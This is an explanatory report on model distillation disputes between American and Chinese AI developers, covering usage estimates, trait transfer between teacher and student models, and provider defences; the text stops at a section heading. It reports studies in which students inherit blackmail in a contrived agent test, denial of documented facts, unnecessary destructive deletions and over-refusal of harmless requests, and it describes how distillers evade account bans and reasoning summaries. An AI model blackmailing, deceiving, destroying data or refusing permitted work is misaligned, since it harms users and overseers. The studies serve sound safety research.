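On 27 July, days after Washington had threatened sanctions, China's commerce ministry in turn accused many American AI companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). At least one company, Nvidia, has done so, openly training its Open-SWE-Traces agents on trajectories from MiniMax and Alibaba models. Both governments call the practice distillation, but Washington objects to the use of fraudulent accounts and resellers, and Nvidia needed neither because the models are open-weight and it could run them itself.

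The best evidence from outside the American companies comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

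These papers show that Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have openly trained on American models' outputs. But the papers describe small projects with OpenAI models and do not confirm the secret campaigns against Claude. Reuters also found no official instructions to copy American models, although government policy encourages distillation in general. The agencies' phrase about government awareness may refer to little more than this general encouragement.

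The sharpest disagreement is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

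## How much the collected outputs helped Chinese developers

US agencies and Anthropic believe that the outputs of American models have helped Chinese developers a great deal. Nathan Lambert thinks they have helped modestly and that the benefit is shrinking. Nobody has published a measurement, so both sides argue from indirect evidence.

The agencies make the strongest claim. Their advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. But a method can be central to a company's strategy and still help it little. Anthropic comes closer to measuring the benefit. It says its own experiments found "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It published no figures, and the campaigns ranged from 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, so it is unclear how many exchanges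 the experiments used. Anthropic also doesn't say what it compared the distilled model with, which matters because a student model with no training in agentic work would gain from almost any competent teacher model.

Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' post-training. In a later post, he argued that distillation is mainly useful for supplying the first examples in a field where American models are far ahead. The developer then has to generate and filter much more data and run extensive RL on the student's own attempts. He thinks that as RL has grown, imitation accounts for less of the final performance.

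In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She added that public information doesn't show how big the boost is. Helen Toner heads a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

### From exchanges to tokens

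The February counts for Moonshot and MiniMax add up to 16.4 million exchanges. Lambert assumed that each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

He rounded this to 150–400 billion tokens and called it enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's SFT set had 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times that size would be very reasonable. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5–3.8 trillion tokens. For comparison, the larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion.

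The estimate depends on the length of an exchange, which Lambert was guessing. His range suits a hard question answered with a long reasoning trace, but an agent's exchange is a single turn, which can be much shorter. In Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, the teacher models wrote about 23,700 tokens over 88 turns, or roughly 270 per turn. Each request also repeats the earlier conversation, so treating that text as new material would count the same words dozens of times.

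| New tokens per exchange | Basis | Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | Alibaba, May to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | One agent turn in Open-SWE-Traces | 4.4 billion | 41 billion |
| 5,355 | Average example in DeepSeek's R1 dataset | 88 billion | 809 billion |
| 10,000 | Lambert's lower figure | 164 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 25,000 | Lambert's upper figure | 410 billion | 3.8 trillion |

The truth for Alibaba is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, which would make each reply much longer than an ordinary turn. But the campaign also targeted long agentic tasks, which take many turns. Some exchanges in all these campaigns also served other purposes, such as answering customers or cleaning data.

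Even by the lowest figures, the Chinese developers had enough text to teach a model a lot, if it was the right text. DeepSeek trained its six R1 students on about 4.3 billion tokens, and 41 billion tokens is twice the size of Olmo 3's SFT set.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, draws too strong a conclusion from Lambert's estimate. It divides Lambert's total equally among the three companies in the February report and concludes that the resulting volume exceeds R1's SFT set, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude". A third of Lambert's total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude. The equal split also greatly overstates DeepSeek's share, since its 150,000 exchanges would come to at most 3.8 billion tokens.

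Lambert expected those 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and guessed that a small team had collected them. That judgment needs updating, since Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. His caution that volume is a crude measure still holds, because text from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student worse, and working out how to use it is a research problem.

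### What imitation contributes before RL

Chinese developers have published training methods that don't need Claude, which supports Lambert's view that they do much of the work themselves. DeepSeek's first RL run used no worked examples, and several companies have since distilled their own specialist models into one.

But judging imitation by its share of the final score is misleading. CNAS points out that a model that can solve more problems after SFT can also learn from harder ones during RL. In the experiment by Raoof and colleagues, RL added 12 points to a small coding agent's score after SFT, but RL without SFT made the agent worse.

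A developer can also get examples for SFT without Claude, by using an open-weight teacher or paying people to write them. A large base model will also solve some problems unaided, and the developer can train it on those solutions and repeat the process. This takes more time and computing power, so losing access to Claude would probably slow a capable developer down without stopping it.

RL can also use a teacher model to grade the student's outputs. CNAS notes that checking whether a program still works the same way after a complete rewrite in another language takes more ability than checking a sum. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Xiaomi used Claude for grading. Lambert doubts this helped much, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest Claude models cost too much to use throughout an RL run.

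Published methods are weaker evidence about where the data came from, because developers tend to describe their algorithms in detail but only outline their training text. A company that had broken Anthropic's terms would also have little reason to mention it.

### Release dates

The argument over timing concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 15 July. A week later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

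Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first launch on 9 June, 36 days before K3's. That is still far too little time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), but it could be enough for a late round of SFT. All of the post-training for the much smaller Olmo 3 took nine days, and MiniMax once switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, and that is the more likely reading, but the dates don't prove it.

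They also rule out only one teacher model. Moonshot was collecting text from older Claude models before February, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

Dates also limit how much Alibaba's exchanges can have helped its models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, another Washington think tank, gives an earlier Anthropic count of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June and could have helped only models that Alibaba finished in the summer or later.

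### Models that call themselves Claude

Some Chinese models have identified themselves to users as Claude. Lambert's explanation is that next-token training teaches a model which words often occur together, so a student trained on enough of Claude's text will sometimes give Claude's name as its own.

When a model calls itself Claude, that is good evidence that its training data included Claude's text, but a model needs far fewer examples to pick up a verbal habit than to learn a skill. In the 2023 experiments with ShareGPT conversations, the student model picked up ChatGPT's style almost at once, while its exam scores improved slowly. A model could call itself Claude after training on very little of Claude's text, or because its web data contained enough of it.

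Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so some customers who asked Kimi for its name and were told "Claude" may really have been talking to Claude. Testing a downloaded copy of the model avoids this problem.

A model that never mentions Claude may still have been trained on Claude's outputs, because a developer can delete the name from its data. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, the collected text would already have contained MiniMax's name.

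### The gap between American and Chinese models

SCSP tracks the gap between American and Chinese models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP estimates from the chart that the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The lead had grown to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

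These dates fit poorly with a US official's claim to Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. The agencies trace the campaigns back to "at least late 2024", but almost all of the narrowing had happened by January 2025. The American lead then tripled over ten months in which, according to the agencies, the campaigns were under way. Earlier, unrecorded distillation may have contributed to the narrowing, and the lead might have grown even more without the campaigns. SCSP itself warns that "Convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese developers with real engineering gains.

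Differences between benchmarks don't show how much the collected outputs helped. CNAS says Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Science and coding skills may be easier to distil, but Chinese companies may also have concentrated on them because customers find them useful. CNAS concludes that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

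Distillation can help much more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with ordinary models and found that an ordinary model would need several times the pretraining compute to match them on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics test. A company could make either gain look typical by choosing which benchmarks to report.

Observers also disagree about whether distillation could take Chinese developers past the frontier. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers this year, writes in Interconnected that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher. He suggests that allowing some distillation might therefore help keep a competitor behind.

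That is roughly true of pure imitation, where the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. But developers also filter out the teacher's mistakes and train the student further with RL. Lyu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student slightly outscored its 72-billion-parameter teacher this way, though training on similar questions helped. Lambert thinks it unlikely that a Chinese model will overtake American frontier models through distillation, but he doesn't rule it out. A policy that assumed a student can't surpass its teacher would be risky.

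### Data, computing power and chip controls

Xu sees distillation mainly as a way to make up for missing data. American developers buy examples and evaluations from companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which hire software engineers and other professionals to produce them. China has no comparable industry, and one team told his group that it had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. He expects a cutoff from distillation to be a temporary setback, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment.

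He also argued that independent companies such as Moonshot need distillation more than developers inside large technology groups, which have data from their other businesses. When he wrote, Anthropic had not yet named Alibaba, to which it later attributed most of the exchanges it counted. Alibaba evidently still found Claude's outputs attractive despite having its own data, though its heavy use doesn't show that it depended on Claude.

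CNAS treats the weak data industry as a sign of dependence. It also argues that if distillation weren't worthwhile for such capable companies in such a competitive market, pursuing it would be "a remarkable strategic error". This is a fair argument that the benefits exceeded the costs, but the costs may have been low, since SecureWorld describes resellers offering access at a fraction of the official price.

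Distillation also substitutes for chips. Lambert points out that a Chinese developer may have more money than it can spend on chips, because export controls limit the supply. Buying a model's outputs lets the developer spend some of that money on computing done on someone else's machines.

A rough calculation shows how much this might save. Generating text takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If Alibaba had used a model like R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, to write 3.8 trillion tokens, it would have needed

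2 × 37 billion × 3.8 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ operations

This is about 7% of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for training R1. Generation uses processors less efficiently than training, and Claude may be a larger model, so the computing saved could be several times greater. But the more important benefit is probably access to a better teacher model than Alibaba could run itself.

Training on the text takes about three times as many operations as generating it. Training a student model the size of R1 on 3.8 trillion tokens, in one pass, would take 1,000 H100 processors about 24 days. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger than R1, and at one byte per parameter its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

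These campaigns therefore show what distillation adds for companies that already have large clusters and experienced RL teams. They are poor evidence of what a small group could do with the same text, most of which it couldn't afford to train on. The open coding agents are much better evidence of that.

Distillation leaves even the large Chinese developers with much of their disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that both Chinese companies spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. If distillation let a company get three times as much out of its processors, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold. Just Security puts the Chinese lag at about seven months on average since 2023 and attributes it partly to America's advantage in computing power.

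IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that distillation partly circumvents export controls on chips, because a developer can gain capabilities through an API without importing any. But using the outputs at scale still takes a lot of computing power, so the controls also limit distillation. Lambert expects restrictions on chips to have far more effect than restrictions on outputs, since getting into a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

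Moonshot's own planning supports his view. The company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that new computing restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

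The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes these delays to both the new computing rules and tighter safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. Because both changed, the delays alone don't show which mattered more.

### What would settle the question

According to CNAS, the direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without it. CNAS considers this infeasible because outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

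A smaller experiment could answer most of the question. If developers mainly use the collected text after pretraining, as Lambert believes, researchers could train four versions of a base model that anyone can download.

| Source of the first examples | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight teacher | A | C |
| Claude | B | D |

The RL would have to be identical in both rows. If D beat C by as much as B beat A, Claude's text would have value that RL doesn't replace. If the difference mostly disappeared after RL, Lambert would be right. The comparison with an open-weight teacher matters because Chinese developers could still use one if they lost access to Claude. The tests should also include tasks that open-weight models can't yet do, where Lambert expects frontier outputs to help most.

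Anthropic is best placed to run this experiment and may already have some of the results. It could start by publishing which student model it trained in its own research, how many exchanges it used, and what it compared the model with. It could also publish how many tokens Claude generated in each campaign, since current estimates differ by a factor of more than 90. The Chinese companies could disclose how much of their SFT text came from each outside model.

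## Which traits and safeguards pass to the student

A student that learns a skill from its teacher can also pick up the teacher's preferences and faults, sometimes from text that never mentions them. It is less likely to learn to refuse dangerous requests, because the prompts used for distillation rarely include any that the teacher would refuse.

### A favourite animal hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the strangest version of this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

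1. A standing instruction tells a model that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, 30,000 times.
3. A filter removes anything that isn't a properly formatted list, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on those lists, without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal.

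A second student trains on numbers the model generates without the instruction, which shows the effect of number training alone. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original study removed 23–38% of the lists.

The replication confirmed the general finding, and the effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. The control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. A simple classifier could hardly tell the panda-loving teacher's number lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50.

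Vo and colleagues extended the experiment to a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of Qwen trained on its predecessor's numbers. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. When the researchers removed Qwen's default instruction, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed the trait. Testing behaviour under one prompt can therefore miss something the student has learned.

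### Why the starting model matters

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed only if the teacher and student came from the same base model or very similar ones. They also proved a result that helps explain this. Zhang and Chen summarise the idea in two steps in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

Write Δ for the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and J for a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the original model and tries to match those outputs takes a first step proportional to

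JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is proportional to

Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. So the first step takes the student partly towards the teacher if the outputs reveal the change at all, whatever the training text is about.

Suppose the score of a digit equals 3a + b, where a and b are parameters that both start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves a to 0.2 and b to −0.1, which raises the digit's score by 0.5. A student can match that score by moving a to 0.15 and b to 0.05. It has moved b the wrong way but copied most of the change in a. If a also controls the preference for owls, the student's preference for owls increases, although it has trained only on digits. In an unrelated model, the parameters that affect the digit's score may not affect the preference for owls.

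The proof covers only the first training step, and only a teacher that has stayed close to the starting point it shares with the student. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested the condition on the teacher using small networks that read handwritten digits. They trained the student on random noise to match three of the teacher's outputs that had played no part in the teacher's own training. The student recognised 54.3% of digits, compared with 10% by chance. When larger training steps took the teacher far from the shared starting point, the student's accuracy fell to 10.4%, although the teacher still recognised 94.8%.

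A teacher that gets its trait from an instruction has the same parameters as the student, so the proof doesn't directly apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction mostly shifts the model's internal activity in one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student nearly the same shift. Undoing this shift removed more than half of the student's acquired preference. The corresponding shift in one model did not help it predict another model's numbers, which is consistent with the trait failing to pass between them.

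Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained a small set of added parameters, the method Kang and colleagues used for their small agents, but not when they trained the whole model. Researchers disagree about whether the effect is an artefact of training only added parameters or whether this result is a clue to how it works. Either way, a developer that trains its own base model on Claude's text is unlikely to inherit much this way. The risk is greater for a company that distils one version of its model into another.

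### Traits that cross model families

Other traits do pass between different models, and researchers don't yet know how. In 2026 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied what it calls hereditary traits. Its paper *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes two that depended on the teacher. One was refusing to believe that the year was 2026, and the other was blackmail in a contrived test where an agent discovers compromising information it could use as leverage.

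The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash's base model on different teachers' answers to them. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher, the student showed both traits. With Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the traits largely disappeared. The two Gemini models had different starting parameters, so the result doesn't fit the usual account of subliminal learning, in which teacher and student start from the same ones.

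Dropping the 540 prompts that led to role-play hardly changed the student's blackmail rate, but keeping them and substituting Olmo's answers reduced it sharply. Without those prompts, the student seems to have inferred how to respond from the teacher's habits elsewhere in the data, whereas Olmo's answers gave it a different response to learn.

Arthur Conmy reproduced much of this with open-weight models in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, using teachers and students from different companies. Each student trained on answers to about 20,000 general prompts. The table compares the teacher with the student before and after distillation. An AI judge scored the answers.

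| Trait | Teacher | Model before distillation | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying documented facts on topics censored in China | Qwen3.5-9B: 44% | Llama-3.2-3B: 1% | 35% |
| Blackmail in the contrived test | Gemma 4 31B: about 100% | Nemotron 3 Super: 5% | 26% |

A filter flagged only four of the 20,000 Qwen answers as being about sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them before training the student in the first row. The untouched Llama was a base model with little training in answering questions, so part of the increase may come from learning to give firm answers. But adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model cut the rate to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. Blackmail transferred less consistently, and did not pass from Gemma to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model at all.

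In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran a more controlled experiment using two altered copies of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less willing. Both copies and the original answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three answered correctly. They then tested the students as agents that had to choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

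IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm in 28% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 45% after learning from the unaltered teacher and 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Since the questions and the training were the same, the differences must come from the teachers' wording. Excluding about 2% of the tokens, at positions where the two altered teachers would have chosen different tokens, cut the gap between their Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap. Students of similarly altered Mistral teachers showed a weaker and less consistent effect.

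On-policy distillation also passed on the trait, even though the students wrote all the text and the teachers only scored it. More data may strengthen such effects. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured effect was more than four times as large with 60,000 examples as with 10,000. It still grew strongly with more data when the loss excluded, in each example, the first token where the teacher differed from the untrained student.

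Agents' trajectories can carry traits in the same way. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete things unnecessarily. They then collected its trajectories on tasks such as reading files and writing reports, and trained students only on those without any destructive action. Tang and Yen cite this work as showing that unsafe behaviour can pass between model families through cleaned trajectories. A builder who downloads trajectories should therefore test the teacher's behaviour as well as inspect the files.

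### Anthropic's claims about safeguards

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September, it was saying that the safeguards "do not transfer".

Some of Claude's safeguards are designed to operate outside the model, so a student can't learn them from its answers. For example, Anthropic screens requests with separate classifiers and restricts who can use certain biological capabilities. A student could copy Claude's refusals, however, because they are text.

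Refusals are often missing from the distillation data. Distillers mostly ask about mathematics, code and tool use, where the teacher has no reason to refuse, and a filter for correct answers discards any refusals that occur. Among the 10,000 general prompts in Google DeepMind's experiment, only 210 led either Gemini or Olmo's teachers to refuse.

Anthropic also says that, in its own research, distillation from a frontier model helped students reach dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, even when the collected text contained little about those fields. It gives no figures. The claim is plausible for hacking, which relies on the coding and tool use that the campaigns targeted. It is less obviously so for biology, because DeepSeek's students gained less in science than in mathematics, though a large student might make better use of biology it had already learned. RL that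 improved the same general skills could create the same danger without a teacher model.

### Whether distillation or fine-tuning removes refusals

A student that starts from a base model may have little refusal behavior to lose. If it starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, almost any fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even on harmless text. To attribute weaker refusals specifically to distillation, researchers need to keep the questions and training the same and change only the source of the answers.

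Tang and Yen compared three Qwen teachers and found no consistent effect on their students' refusals. But the teachers refused at almost the same rate, so there was little difference to pass on. The original teacher complied with 4.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. Its Qwen2.5-7B student complied with 21%, and its Granite student with 9%. Both students learned from the same teacher's answers, so their earlier training probably explains much of the difference between them.

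Adding refusals to the training data doesn't always make the student safer either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), three models became easier to trick into harmful answers after fine-tuning on a teacher's safe responses. The effect depended on the choice of examples. When the data contained only simple refusals, the success rate of such tricks fell by 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B, but still rose by 7.0 for Gemma-2-2B. All three models also got worse at school mathematics.

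Refusals that survive distillation may be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether a Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 refused depended largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that the student may have copied the form of deliberation without its full function, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that distillation was the cause.

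### Restoring refusals

A distiller can add safety training after distillation, but the method matters a great deal. Tang and Yen tried two methods on the students of the unaltered Qwen3-32B: SFT on safe answers and preference training on pairs of answers.

| Student | Safety training | Avoids harm as an agent | Complies with harmful requests | Held-out exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 21.0% | 54.8% |
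| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 3.1% | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Preference training | 52.1% | 7.0% | 56.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 9.0% | 62.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | SFT | 7.6% | 64.5% | 36.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Preference training | 72.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning made both students far worse, while preference training improved them with little change in exam scores. Preference training also made Granite more cautious when only property was at risk, but it didn't remove the teacher's influence. After the same preference training, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in only 39.3% of cases if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher.

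Training on another model's refusals can also make a student safer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% safety gain for a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 trained on Qwen3-8B's safety data, but the student's reasoning got worse. The paper instead proposes training the student on refusals it writes itself under a special instruction, which leaves its reasoning intact.

Too much safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-tuned versions of that R1 student refused 36.4% and 41.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%. *SafeSteer* (2026) avoided this with on-policy distillation. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student became safer without copying this over-refusal.

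## Technical defences against distillation

A provider can make its model's outputs harder to get, harder to learn from or easier to trace. Large distillers have repeatedly evaded access limits, and researchers have mostly tested methods of making outputs harder to learn from on small models.

### Access and identity checks

In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often used to open fraudulent accounts. By September, it could also demand proof of identity from accounts that showed signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail this identity check.

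Bans alone did not stop the largest campaign, in which Alibaba ran a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Identity checks make each new account more expensive but are less useful against resellers who use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, because the real account holders would pass them.

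A stricter option is to offer a model only to selected customers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, both restricted this way, but nobody else can use them. Restricted access can also fail. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' summary of an Anthropic document. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers distillation by far the most worrying use of such access.

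### Detecting coordinated accounts

A distiller's individual requests can look like anyone else's, so providers compare requests across accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It has built classifiers to detect such patterns and prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare records, because distillers spread their requests over several services.

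Because few customers are distillers, a detector is likely to flag many honest ones by mistake. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so a provider that banned every flagged account would be wrong about nine times out of ten. Combining several signals reduces the errors. Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together.

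A provider can only compare requests over time if it keeps them, so customers lose some privacy. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had chosen zero retention. It says this is to detect cyberattacks and weapons development, but the same records could help it find distillers.

Anthropic's bans and its reports on named companies show that detection works in practice but often comes too late. Claude had already answered the 151 million requests that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) infer from public reports that providers mostly recognise campaigns in hindsight. They consider real-time detection across many requests a very important goal for future research.

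Detection is also less likely to catch a small builder. Kang and colleagues trained useful small agents on about 2,000 trajectories, while Anthropic's definition of a successful attack, as ai.rud.is summarises it, starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

OpenAI encrypts its models' reasoning, and Anthropic returns at most a summary. Customers lose a way of checking the model's work, and Anthropic still charges them for the full reasoning rather than the summary. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer may not help, because according to prompting notes on jc-aiwiki, an instruction to show its thinking can make Fable 5 refuse.

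With Fable 5, Anthropic extended summarisation to the comments an agent writes between tool calls, such as its reason for opening a file. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rewrites comments of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. To test its defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its own service. According to ai.rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the fine-tuned models' gains in agentic coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

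Javaheri and colleagues point out that such tests, including Anthropic's, stop after SFT, while a serious developer would go on to RL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on full reasoning traces from an open-weight teacher, and another on material derived only from summaries of those traces. The second student did worse after SFT, but after RL the students scored essentially the same on the two harder mathematics tests. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

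A likely reason is that a student needs only occasional successes for RL to work. If it solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64. RL can then reward the successful attempts and make them more common. Javaheri and colleagues found that SFT on a teacher's text increased the chance of success over many attempts more than RL did, while RL improved single-attempt accuracy more. Imperfect text can therefore be enough to give the student some successes for RL to reward.

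The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics, so the result may not hold for large coding agents. But it means Anthropic's measurements after SFT probably overstate the protection against developers who can afford RL. Outsiders have also sometimes recovered hidden reasoning.

Summaries have other uses, such as keeping a memorised password out of the model's visible reasoning. They also make distillers do extra work, although Javaheri and colleagues consider that work small compared with RL.

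### Preserved thinking

The conversation that a harness sends back to Claude at every turn includes Claude's earlier reasoning in encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the API checks that each block returns with the same standing instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the API rejects the request by default. Developers can choose to have the API remove the affected blocks instead, and Claude then continues without that part of its reasoning.

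Honest developers often edit earlier turns to shorten a long conversation, insert a reminder or change the available tools. Anthropic has introduced replacements for these edits, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Removing the blocks is a stopgap, because Claude may then write many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

The restriction covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. This makes older accounts more valuable to a distiller, and resellers already use stolen keys. Enforcement can also vary when customers reach Claude through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, says that enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

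On Fable 5.2 and several other recent models, a reasoning block also works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. This makes it harder for a distiller to continue with old transcripts after a ban. Anthropic has not published any measurement of how much either rule reduces distillation.

### Refusals and altered responses

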